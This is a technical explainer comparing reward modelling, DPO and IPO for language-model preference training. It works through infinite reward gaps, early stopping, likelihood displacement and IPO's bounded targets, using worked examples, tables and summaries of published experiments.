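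An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how stopping training early can help. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood puts its reward infinitely far above the first option's, and a policy that follows the learned rewards picks the wrong option. After a single gradient step, however, the first option still ranks highest, because it has about 460 net wins and the third has one. Stopping early limits how far the reward of a rarely compared option can rise, so it would also hold back such an option if it really were better.

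Zhu and colleagues also tested language models. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, sampled preference labels from it, and trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The loss on held-out data began to rise after one or two epochs, so they trained a policy by reinforcement learning against the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Even with this early stopping, the policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, while it kept rising when the reward model was trained with smoothed labels. They never trained a policy against a later checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse an overtrained reward model would have been.

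Published measurements of reward gaps over the course of training seem to be rare, and the usual benchmarks don't measure the size of the gap. Accuracy on RewardBench depends only on which response scores higher, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves it unchanged. When Xie and colleagues tried Hong and colleagues' regularizer, which limits the size of the rewards, average accuracy only changed from 72.25% to 72.23%.

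*SoliReward* (2025), which studies reward models for generated video, provides some evidence that the spread of scores matters apart from accuracy. A reward model that also learned from ties was about as accurate as a plain Bradley–Terry model, but it gave the top-ranked samples smaller advantages over the rest of their group. Reinforcement learning against it produced better results. The comparison changed the training data, not the training time, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

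The reinforcement learning algorithm can also cancel part of the protection that underfitting provides. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If underfitting halves every gap, this division cancels the change. When the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, a uniformly underfitted reward model therefore restrains the policy no more than a fully trained one. Underfitting then helps only if it shrinks some gaps more than others, for example by holding back the scores of responses with few comparisons.

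## The criticism of direct preference optimization

Azar and colleagues argue that DPO is prone to overfitting because the KL penalty stops restraining the policy when preferences are unanimous. A later paper proves the stronger result that some policies that minimize the DPO loss almost never produce the preferred responses. Both results describe the exact minimum of the loss, which no training run reaches, so how much the criticism matters in practice depends on how close real runs get to it.

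### How the KL penalty loses its effect

If everyone prefers A to B, then p = 1 and the reward gap Δ is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of A against B by e^(Δ/β). An infinite gap divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the policy gives B a probability of 0.

The penalty can't prevent this because the penalty for dropping a response is finite. If the reference policy produces B with probability q, and the new policy never produces B and scales up the probabilities of all other responses in proportion, the KL divergence is −log(1 − q). That is 0.69 if q is 50% and only 0.01 if q is 1%. It is still finite after multiplying by β, while the reward for avoiding B has no limit.

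When the reward gap is finite, a larger β does keep the optimal policy closer to the reference policy. For example, if A is preferred to B 99% of the time, the gap is 4.60. With a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces B 1% of the time at β = 1 and 27% at β = 4.6. Keeping B at 27% requires a β of 6.91 if the preference is 99.9% and 9.21 if it is 99.99%. As Azar and colleagues note, the regularization weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

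"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" attributes this overfitting to the use of log-odds as the reward. Raising the probability of winning from 50% to 75% adds 1.10 to the reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.66%. A policy that maximizes log-odds therefore gains as much from the second improvement as from the first, though few people would consider them equally valuable.

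The same thing happens with small samples even when people in the population disagree. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer A, but the few recorded votes all favour A. The estimated probability that A is preferred is therefore 1, and the optimal policy again gives B zero probability.

How much this matters for a single pair depends on β. At β = 1, the true 80% preference would multiply the odds of A by 4, so an infinite factor is a serious error. At β = 0.1, the true preference would multiply them by 4^10, or about a million, so B almost disappears even with perfect data. The error is worse when the only label comes from the minority, because the optimal policy then drops the response most people prefer.

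### Many policies minimize the loss

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on how the odds between its two responses have changed. It doesn't determine how much probability the pair should have in total. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out what follows when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that a policy minimizes the DPO loss if and only if the rejected responses have a total probability of 0 and every chosen response has a probability above 0. (Strictly, a policy of this kind can only approach 0, so the minimum is a limit.)

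The chosen responses need only have a positive probability, however small. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains only one comparison, in which A beat B.

| Policy | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (never compared) | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Drop B, keep the rest in proportion | 0.11 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
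| Move everything to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Move almost everything to C | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.999999 | 0 | 0.22 |

The last three policies all have the lowest possible loss, although one always produces the preferred response and another almost never does. C could be an excellent response or gibberish. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change the endpoint of training.

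They also argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, since preference datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and the policies have billions of parameters. This supports the claim that a large model could reach one of these minima, but it doesn't show which one training would lead to.

With one pair and separate parameters for each response, gradient descent leads to the third row of the table. Each step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When h reaches 20, A has 99.96% of the probability. In this simple setting, the preferred response can lose probability only if the responses share parameters, as they do in any language model.

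### How a preferred response can lose probability

Fisch and colleagues illustrate the effect of shared parameters with a bag-of-words model. It draws each word of a response independently from one set of word probabilities, regardless of context or order. Every word has a score. A DPO step raises the scores of words that occur more often in the chosen response than in the rejected one, lowers the scores of words that occur less often, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

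For example, a vocabulary might have four equally likely words: *the*, *cat*, *dog* and *sat*. If the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat", training raises the score of *cat* and lowers the score of *dog* by the same amount. But the four probabilities must add up to 1, so as *cat* becomes very likely, *the* and *sat* become rare, even though the chosen response needs both.

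| h | "the cat sat" (chosen) | "the dog sat" (rejected) | "cat cat cat" (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.39 | 2.2% | 0.55% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.0000002% | 96% |

The chosen response's probability first rises slightly and then drops nearly to zero, while the loss falls throughout. Fisch and colleagues prove that for any pair of responses of equal length, an upper limit on the chosen response's probability never rises during training. They also prove that probability moves towards responses that repeat the word with the largest difference in counts.

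The harm is greatest when the two sentences are similar. If they had no words in common and no repeated words, all three words of the chosen sentence would gain probability equally, and the sentence would become more likely. When only one word differs, the whole gap has to come from that word, and the other words become less likely. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because stopping soon enough to protect similar pairs may leave dissimilar pairs undertrained.

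A real language model can make *cat* more likely after *the* without making it more likely everywhere, so it doesn't have to behave this badly. But in practice preferred responses often lose probability, which is called *likelihood displacement*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell on a test set, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs. Citing several earlier studies, it also lists similarity between the two responses as an important cause.

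But displacement doesn't require an infinite gap. If three of four judges pick A, the best value of βh is log 3, but a policy can reach it while making both A and B a thousand times rarer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains this by showing that the same DPO loss can be derived from an objective whose penalty sum includes only responses in the dataset. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether the policy should stay close to the reference on all the other responses.

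The altered objective can have a quite different best policy. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, that policy gives every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues consider this condition mild, because a prompt usually has only two responses in the dataset and a vast number outside it. Their result shows that the DPO loss permits displacement, but not that training must cause it, since the original objective leads to the same loss.

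### Whether DPO is to blame

An exact maximum-likelihood reward model would cause the same problem. DPO and reinforcement learning with such a reward model have the same optimum for any choice probability p below 1, so the reward gap grows without bound in both as p approaches 1. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable in principle. Their case against DPO in particular depends on reward models being underfitted in practice.

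Multiple minima are also a problem for the older method of fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. In the three-response example, no comparison involves C, so its maximum-likelihood reward is undetermined. A reward model that scores C far above A can still fit the data perfectly, and reinforcement learning against it would move nearly all the probability to C.

The gap is infinite because the Bradley–Terry likelihood is maximized without a penalty on the gap's size. The KL penalty determines how far the policy should move for a given reward, but it doesn't limit the estimated reward. With ten unanimous votes and a ridge penalty of λ = 1, the gap is 1.63, so h is 1.63 at β = 1 and 16.3 at β = 0.1, and β again controls how far the policy moves. Putting the same ridge penalty on βh in the DPO loss would give exactly the same values.

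The problem is partly due to DPO. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, so if it starts to produce C, the reward model scores C and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO trains only on the recorded pairs, and the probability of C changes as a side effect of the shared parameters. A good reward model may generalize sensibly to C, though the pairwise data doesn't guarantee it.

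The equivalence between the two routes also assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a policy with a limited number of parameters can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO fits a different one, and the argument that it must find the same policy as exact reward modelling no longer applies.

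### Chance unanimity and true consensus

"Overfitting" refers to two different problems here. In the first, the population is divided but the sample happens to be unanimous. An infinite gap is then a bad estimate, and testing on new labels would reveal the error. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the expected loss on new labels reaches its minimum of 0.50 at a gap of 1.39. At a gap of 10 it is 2.00, because the model gives almost no probability to B, which 20% of people prefer. Collecting more labels can help, as can stopping training when the held-out loss rises.

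In the second case, everyone really prefers A. New labels always favor A, so the held-out loss for this pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and more labels only make the gap grow faster. The model predicts new choices better and better, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. The objection must be that a probability of 1 shouldn't imply an infinite reward gap. This objection is reasonable if B only has a typo, but much less so if B recommends a lethal dose.

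*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how DPO, given exact choice probabilities, makes a response more likely if its true probability of winning is higher than the one the policy implies. The increase stops when the two probabilities match. This can happen when the population is divided, but not when it is unanimous, because the true probability is then 1 and the implied probability never reaches it.

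Mistakes in the labels can restore the balance. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that if a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the log-ratio gap settles at

h = (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε).

With 5% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, the limit on h is 29. Without flipped labels, h grows without limit. The limit also disappears if the network memorizes the flipped labels, as does any limit that comes from conflicting labels on similar pairs.

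### What a finite training run does

The most direct reply to the criticism is that training stops before the reward gap becomes infinite. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that a pair's reward gap stops changing once the pair's gradient falls below a tolerance g. The tolerance represents everything that ends progress in a real run, including random noise in the updates, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps.

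The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to h has size βσ(−βh). Setting this equal to g and solving for h gives

h = (1/β) · log(β/g − 1), provided that β > 2g.

At the start of training h = 0, and the gradient is β/2. If β is 2g or less, the gradient is already below the tolerance and the policy never moves. With g = 0.001, the formula gives:

| β | h when training stops | Factor by which the odds of A against B rise | Implicit reward gap βh |
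|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 999 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 9 × 10^19 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 3 × 10^95 | 2.2 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering β at first lets the policy move further, as the usual interpretation of β predicts. But β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small value makes the updates too weak to have much effect. In this model, h is largest when β is about 4.6 times the tolerance.

Stopping after a fixed amount of training gives the same pattern without assuming a tolerance. Xu and colleagues solve the equation for h under gradient flow. Starting from the reference policy, it becomes

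βh + e^(βh) = β²t + 1,

which is the equation for the reward model's gap with β²t in place of t. At t = 10,000, h is 9.2 for β = 1, 46 for β = 0.1, 44 for β = 0.01 and 5 for β = 0.001. If t keeps growing, h becomes infinite for every positive β, as Azar and colleagues claim.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. He used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same learning rate for every β. In a first comparison of four values, the KL divergence per token peaked at 0.83 for β = 0.002 and was 0.54 for β = 0.01. A denser set of runs put the peak slightly higher:

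| β | Mean h on held-out pairs | KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 (one run) | 15 | 0.02 |

The formula gets the shape roughly right but not the details. The position of the peak implies a tolerance of about 0.0006, so the policy shouldn't move at all when β is below 0.0012, but it clearly moved at β = 0.001. Kruzhilov also had to scale the predicted values of h down to about a third of their size to match the measured averages. He notes that the formula describes an idealized single pair, while the measurements average over about 1,900 pairs with very different gaps. Because he estimated the tolerance from the same runs, the fit isn't an independent test of the formula.

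The effect of β also depends on the optimizer. Most language-model training uses AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of the effect of multiplying them by β. Kruzhilov estimates that this cancellation works well for the usual values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, and fails only for tiny ones. In his AdamW runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, policies with β at or below 10^−6 stayed close to the reference, while one with β = 0.001 moved away. With AdamW and the usual values of β, a larger β should therefore still keep the policy closer to the reference.

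The claim that β has no effect is therefore true of the policy that training would eventually reach, but false of the policies people actually train. In the HelpSteer3 runs, raising β from 0.003 to 0.2 reduced the KL divergence about fiftyfold. But β doesn't work as it does in the original objective, where the reward gap is fixed first and β determines how far the policy moves in response. For a unanimous pair in Kruzhilov's model, the reward gap changes with β, from 6.9 at β = 1 to 2.2 at β = 0.01, and also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. As with the reward model, finite training limits how far the policy moves, but the limit doesn't depend on whether the error in the rejected response is a typo or a lethal dose.

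How far a policy has moved can't be inferred from the loss curve either, because the loss depends only on the product βh. Kruzhilov trained two policies on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and one with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. From the end of the first epoch onward, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, yet the first policy's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the second's. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares responses, differed by about 14 percentage points.

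Stopping early can also leave the policy too close to the reference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) observes that if the reference policy favours the rejected response, a policy can reach a low DPO loss while still favouring it. Suppose A is preferred to B, but the reference produces B a thousand times as often as A. With β = 1 and h = 5, the loss is only 0.007, but the policy still produces B almost seven times as often as A. More training would eventually reverse the order, so the growth in h that Azar and colleagues criticize also corrects this error.

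### Growing gaps in trained models

Measurements in trained models also show large gaps, but h must be multiplied by β to give the implicit reward gap. Kruzhilov's largest average h, 152, occurred at β = 0.0025, so the average implicit reward gap was only 0.38, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry choice probability of 59%. At β = 0.2, h averaged only 15, but the implicit reward gap was 3.0, which corresponds to 95%. The policy that had moved furthest from its reference therefore implied a weaker preference than the other, so a large h alone doesn't show that the fitted reward is close to diverging.

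Xu and colleagues report that DPO's gaps grew over time along the predicted logarithmic curve in five families of language models, with no sign of a limit when the labels were clean. To match the theory to real training, they fitted one parameter, an effective β, on clean data. It was between about a quarter and a half of the nominal value. They kept it fixed when they added label noise, and the predictions were then off by about 8%. A finite run can't show that a gap will grow forever, but these results are reasonable evidence that the simple equation describes more than a single isolated pair.

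In other experiments, the gap grew mainly because the rejected responses became less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained small models with a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length and adds a term to keep the chosen responses likely. The implicit reward gap reached about 7, and at least 96% of its growth came from lowering the likelihood of the rejected responses. The added term probably explains why the likelihood of the chosen responses barely changed. The experiment had no control run without this term, so it can't show how much each part of the loss affected the model's other abilities.

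*ACPO* (2026) measured a much larger gap in a model that handles both images and text. Under standard DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell to about +2, while the reward of the rejected responses fell to about −25. A gap of 27 implies that a judge would pick the rejected response about once in 530 billion comparisons, which no preference dataset could confirm. The chosen responses' reward stayed positive, so they were still more likely than under the reference policy. IPO, the alternative Azar and colleagues proposed, hardly changed either reward in the same experiment.

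## Identity preference optimization and its fixed target

DPO and exact reward modelling both give a unanimous pair an infinite gap because both measure a preference by its log-odds. Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced by Azar and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but uses the choice probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss gives every recorded comparison the same finite target for the log-ratio gap h, and that target depends only on β.

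### A general objective

Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives. The policy π produces a response y, and an opponent y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, normally the one that produced the responses in the dataset. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a judge picks y over y′. The policy should maximize

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases. The choice of Ψ fixes how much a given rise in the choice probability is worth. Averaging over opponents gives each response a score,

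g(y) = average over y′ of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)),

which takes the place of the reward. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(g/β), so for two responses h = (g(A) − g(B))/β.

Suppose Ψ is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds. Then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over opponents subtracts the same constant from every reward. The resulting scores have the same gaps as the rewards, so the optimum is the one RLHF and DPO share. The logit grows without bound as the choice probability approaches 1, so a probability of 1 outweighs the penalty.

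IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so the score g(y) is the response's average chance of beating an opponent from μ. This score lies between 0 and 1, so h can't exceed 1/β. Raising a choice probability from 50% to 75% adds 0.25 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.66% adds less than 0.007, even though both changes increase the log-odds by about the same amount. IPO also doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, since average winning chances are defined even when preferences are cyclic.

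### Deriving the squared loss

One could train a reward model to predict g and then run reinforcement learning against it. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works directly on recorded pairs, as DPO's does. They start from the condition that the optimal policy satisfies for every pair, h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/β, and penalize violations by their square:

average of (h(y, y′) − (g(y) − g(y′))/β)²,

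with y and y′ drawn independently from μ. The optimal policy brings this to 0.

But g is unknown. It averages over many opponents, and a dataset often holds a single vote on a single pair. So Azar and colleagues replace g(y) − g(y′) with the label I, which is 1 if the judge picked y and 0 if the judge picked y′:

average of (h(y, y′) − I/β)².

The errors from this substitution cancel over the whole distribution, even though I and g(y) − g(y′) can differ on average for an individual pair. If two responses are equally good, for example, I averages 0.5 while g(y) − g(y′) is 0. To see why the errors cancel, we can write h(y, y′) as u(y) − u(y′), where u = log(π/π_ref), and expand both squares. The h² terms match, and terms without h don't affect the policy, so we only need to compare the products of h with the target.

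- In the average of h · I, the label multiplies u(y) when y wins and −u(y′) when y′ loses. The result is the average of u · g minus the average of u · (1 − g), or the average of u · (2g − 1).
- The average of h · (g(y) − g(y′)) is twice the average of u · g, minus twice the average of u times the average of g. One response wins each comparison, so g averages ½, and the result is again the average of u · (2g − 1).

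The two losses therefore differ by a constant. The cancellation depends on both responses coming from the same distribution.

The last step counts each comparison twice. With the winner listed first, I = 1 and the term is (h − 1/β)². With the loser listed first, I = 0 and h changes sign, which leaves h². The average of the two is

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

Without the constant, this is the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2β))², where h compares the chosen response with the rejected one.

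DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but this one starts to rise once h passes 1/(2β). The published version also multiplies it by β. That leaves the minimum where it was and makes the initial slope −1 for every β. Under gradient flow from the reference policy, h then follows

h = (1 − e^(−2βt))/(2β).

With β = 0.1, the target is 5, and h covers 95% of the distance to it by t = 15. Further training hardly changes h for the pair.

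If several judges vote on the same pair and disagree, some terms of the loss pull h towards 1/(2β) and others towards −1/(2β). When a share p of the judges chooses A, the loss is smallest at h = (p − ½)/β. The table lists h multiplied by β, so its values apply to any β.

| Share choosing A | βh under IPO | βh under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 4.60 |
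| 99.99% | 0.4999 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 0.5 | no finite value |

At the same β, DPO's optimum moves the policy at least four times as far as IPO's. IPO needs a smaller β to move the policy a comparable distance, so comparisons at equal β make it look more conservative than it has to be.

IPO is also far less sensitive than DPO to a few wrong labels. If 5% of the votes on a unanimous pair are flipped at random and β = 0.1, IPO's h settles at 4.5 instead of 5, while DPO's settles at 29 instead of growing without bound.

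### A unanimous preference between two responses

Azar and colleagues work through the case where everyone prefers A to B, and the reference policy and μ both produce each response half the time. When A is compared with a response drawn from μ, that response is B half the time, and A always wins. The other half of the time it is A itself, which counts as a 50% chance of winning. So g(A) is ¾, g(B) is ¼ by the same calculation, and the IPO policy produces A with probability σ(1/(2β)).

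| β | IPO, 100% prefer A | IPO, 80% prefer A | DPO, 100% prefer A | DPO, 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.999999 |

In the IPO columns, β controls the distance from the reference policy whether or not the preference is unanimous, as Azar and colleagues intended. The bound can still allow large changes. At β = 0.1 the policy produces B less than 1% of the time, and at β = 0.01 it would almost never do so.

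The values in the two IPO columns are also close. If a population splits 80 to 20, the correct target is 0.3/β, but a single vote gives 0.5/β four times in five and −0.5/β otherwise. IPO bounds the error from a small sample but doesn't remove it. The errors average out over many such pairs, because 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, whereas DPO's infinite gaps have no average.

### Experiments with a few options

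The paper's experiments are *bandit* problems, in which the policy chooses among a few options without a prompt. The policy has one adjustable score for each of three options, a, b and c. Azar and colleagues trained these scores with the Adam optimizer for 18,000 steps on random batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. Because a never loses, the separation problem recurs, and DPO ended up always choosing a, whatever the value of β. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. At the exact minimum of the IPO loss, a, b and c have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% when β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% when β = 0.1.

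The second published example is meant to show that DPO drops an option that has never won. Azar and colleagues report that DPO did so at every β, while IPO lowered the option's probability gradually. But the printed dataset contains only two comparisons: a beats b in one, and b beats a in the other. Option c never appears, so neither loss depends on its score, and both methods should have stayed at the uniform policy. The November 2023 preprint lists the same two comparisons. A third comparison, in which b beats c, is probably missing. With it, DPO's optimal policy would choose a and b equally often and never choose c, and IPO would give c a probability of 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1, which fits the description.

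The proceedings version adds an example with four options and exact choice probabilities. Each row gives an option's chance of beating the option in each column.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The first three options form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. According to Azar and colleagues, at β = 0.1 IPO picks y4 but DPO picks y1, because y1 beats y2 99% of the time, which inflates y1's reward.

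An exact DPO fit wouldn't do this if all pairs were equally common. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each option's fitted win probabilities must sum to its row total, and a higher reward always means a higher sum. The rewards therefore have the same order as the row totals, with y4 first. Solving the equations gives y4 a reward about 0.85 higher than y1's, so at β = 0.1 DPO should choose y4 about 5,000 times as often as y1, while IPO would choose it 6.7 times as often as y1.

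The argument still holds if some options are sampled more often than others, as long as both members of each pair come from the same distribution. DPO and IPO then rank the options by the same average chance of winning. If the other three options were equally common, y1 would come first only if y2 made up more than 58% of the sample. Averaging the log-odds directly, as the general objective does when Ψ is the logit, gives y4 a score of 0.82 and y1 0.60 when opponents are drawn uniformly. On that measure, y1 would come first if y2's share rose from 25% to 30%. An uneven sample or a different fitting procedure might therefore explain the published result, but Azar and colleagues don't describe how this experiment sampled its pairs.

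Their largest experiment uses 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 options that people are indifferent between. By chance, on average about 230 options will win every comparison they appear in, and another 230 will lose every one. DPO drove some options' log-probabilities down to −57. As β rose, IPO approached the uniform reference policy, while DPO stayed far from it. In a smaller version with 100 options, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons increased, but IPO needed far fewer comparisons.

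These results confirm what the two losses do when an optimizer gets close to their minima. They don't test how well either method learns a real preference, because in the experiments with random votes the reference policy was already the right answer, so a method that learned nothing would have scored perfectly. Azar and colleagues conclude that the experiments suffice to prove IPO better suited to sampled preferences than DPO, but runs with at most 1,000 parameters and no language are too limited to prove that.

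### The same target for a typo and a lethal dose

The IPO loss gives a pair with one vote the target 1/(2β), whatever the two responses contain. The target margin is therefore the same for a response that avoids a typo as for one that gives a safe dose. A hundred unanimous votes also give the same h as one vote. With ridge penalties or added half-votes, the gap grows with the number of judges, so it at least reflects the strength of the evidence.

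A single vote doesn't show how strong a preference is, so any method that uses only that vote must treat all such pairs alike. With more votes, or with a network that pools similar pairs, IPO does respond to how many people agree. For example, an 80% majority gets 60% of the full target. IPO is also steadier than DPO when the mix of data changes. In the earlier example of pooled typo pairs, adding 900 unanimous pairs raises DPO's βh from 3.48 to 5.81, but raises IPO's only from 0.47 to 0.497.

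The drawback of this steadiness is that IPO barely distinguishes between near-unanimous preferences. If judges choose the safe dose 99.99% of the time and the clean spelling 99% of the time, the log-odds differ by a factor of two, but IPO's values differ by only 2%. This discards useful information only if the extra log-odds measured something people care about. IPO replaces an unlimited gap with a fixed one, but both methods infer the strength of a preference from how often people agree.

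### Which opponents the dataset contains

IPO rewards a response for beating the other responses in the dataset, so changing the mix of responses can change which one it favours. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, everyone prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. If all three responses are equally common, A's average win probability is 57% and B's is 63%, so IPO favours B although most people prefer A. If C makes up only 10% of the dataset and A and B are equally common, A's average is 55.5% and B's is 50.5%, so IPO favours A until C's share passes 20%.

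DPO also puts B first when C is common, because no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits the preferences in this example and DPO's exact fit follows the same averages. The objection is stronger against IPO when the Bradley–Terry model is right, because DPO's gaps then don't depend on the pool, while IPO's still do. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, both almost always beat C, and C makes up 98% of the pool. A and B then have nearly the same average chance of winning, and IPO's βh for the pair is 0.005, compared with 0.25 without C. With IPO, adding bad responses to a dataset teaches the policy to avoid them, but it also weakens the distinction between the good ones.

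Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, offer a way around the fixed pool. Their Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy and has a trained preference model label them. The loss stays the same, and the gradient ignores the fact that the policy also determines which pairs appear. Training can only settle at a policy that satisfies

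π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/β),

where p(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response from π itself. Such a policy is the best reply to its own output, given the KL penalty. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither of two players can gain by switching strategy. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average gradient of Online IPO matches the update from self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against a copy of itself.

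With only two responses, g(A) − g(B) equals p − ½ whatever their shares of the pool, so the online and offline versions have the same solution. DPO's solution instead uses log(p/(1 − p)), which equals p − ½ only at p = ½. This is why Calandriello and colleagues find that Online IPO and an online version of DPO have different solutions to a two-response problem unless people are indifferent between the responses.

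Online sampling removes the dependence on old data but makes training depend on the preference model, which has to evaluate responses that people may never have compared. It also loses DPO's main attraction, the convenience of training on a fixed file of pairs.

The derivation fails on some fixed datasets for another reason. In the Instella-MoE data, the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, so the cancellation used to derive the sampled loss does not hold. The loss still has a finite target for each pair, but minimizing it no longer maximizes the average winning chance. When comparisons are sparse, log-ratio gaps can also exceed the ceiling of 1/β. If the only comparisons are a beating b, b beating c and c beating d, once each, all three targets can be met exactly, and the log-ratio gap between a and d is then 3/(2β).

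### Rankings the target cannot reverse

A finite target may be too small to correct a reference policy that favours the wrong response. If the reference produces B e^c times as often as A, training makes A more likely than B only when h exceeds c. Minimizing the IPO loss on a unanimous pair therefore achieves this only if c is below 1/(2β). Training can reverse odds of up to e^5, or 148 to 1, with β = 0.1, but only up to 2.7 to 1 with β = 0.5.

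In the earlier example, the reference produces B a thousand times as often as A, so c = 6.91. With β = 0.1, the optimal IPO policy still produces B 6.7 times as often as A. Ranking the pair correctly would require h to exceed its target, which would raise the loss. The correct order is optimal only if β is below 0.072. DPO's optimum would reverse the reference's order at any β, because its h has no limit.

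Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO realizes little of this advantage in practice. They prove that a DPO policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc), and they extend the analysis to IPO. In the thousand-to-one example, DPO's loss would have to fall from 0.69 to 0.41 at β = 0.1. They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with DPO on Anthropic's dataset. When the validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly were in the right order.

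Published models show the same pattern. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with human comparisons, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 42% of comparisons. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised this to 54%. Chen and colleagues calculate that exact optimization would have achieved at least 90% without the length correction. So whether the target is sometimes too small or infinite matters less in a short training run than at the optimum.

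A wrong ranking isn't necessarily a fault, either. The probability of a long response depends heavily on its length and wording, and a policy can write good answers without giving the preferred response the higher probability in every recorded pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy at first rose together with the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the model's output. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A limit on h will sometimes preserve a wrong ranking, but its purpose is to prevent the damage from moving too far.

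### Responses missing from the data

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO objective has a single best policy if the responses in the dataset cover everything the reference policy can produce. Language-model datasets never come close to this coverage. In the paper's counterexample, the reference policy produces three responses equally often, but the dataset compares only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between those two then minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

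Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, make this their main objection to both methods and conclude that the KL penalty fails in IPO too. A policy could meet the IPO target exactly and still almost always produce a response that nobody has judged.

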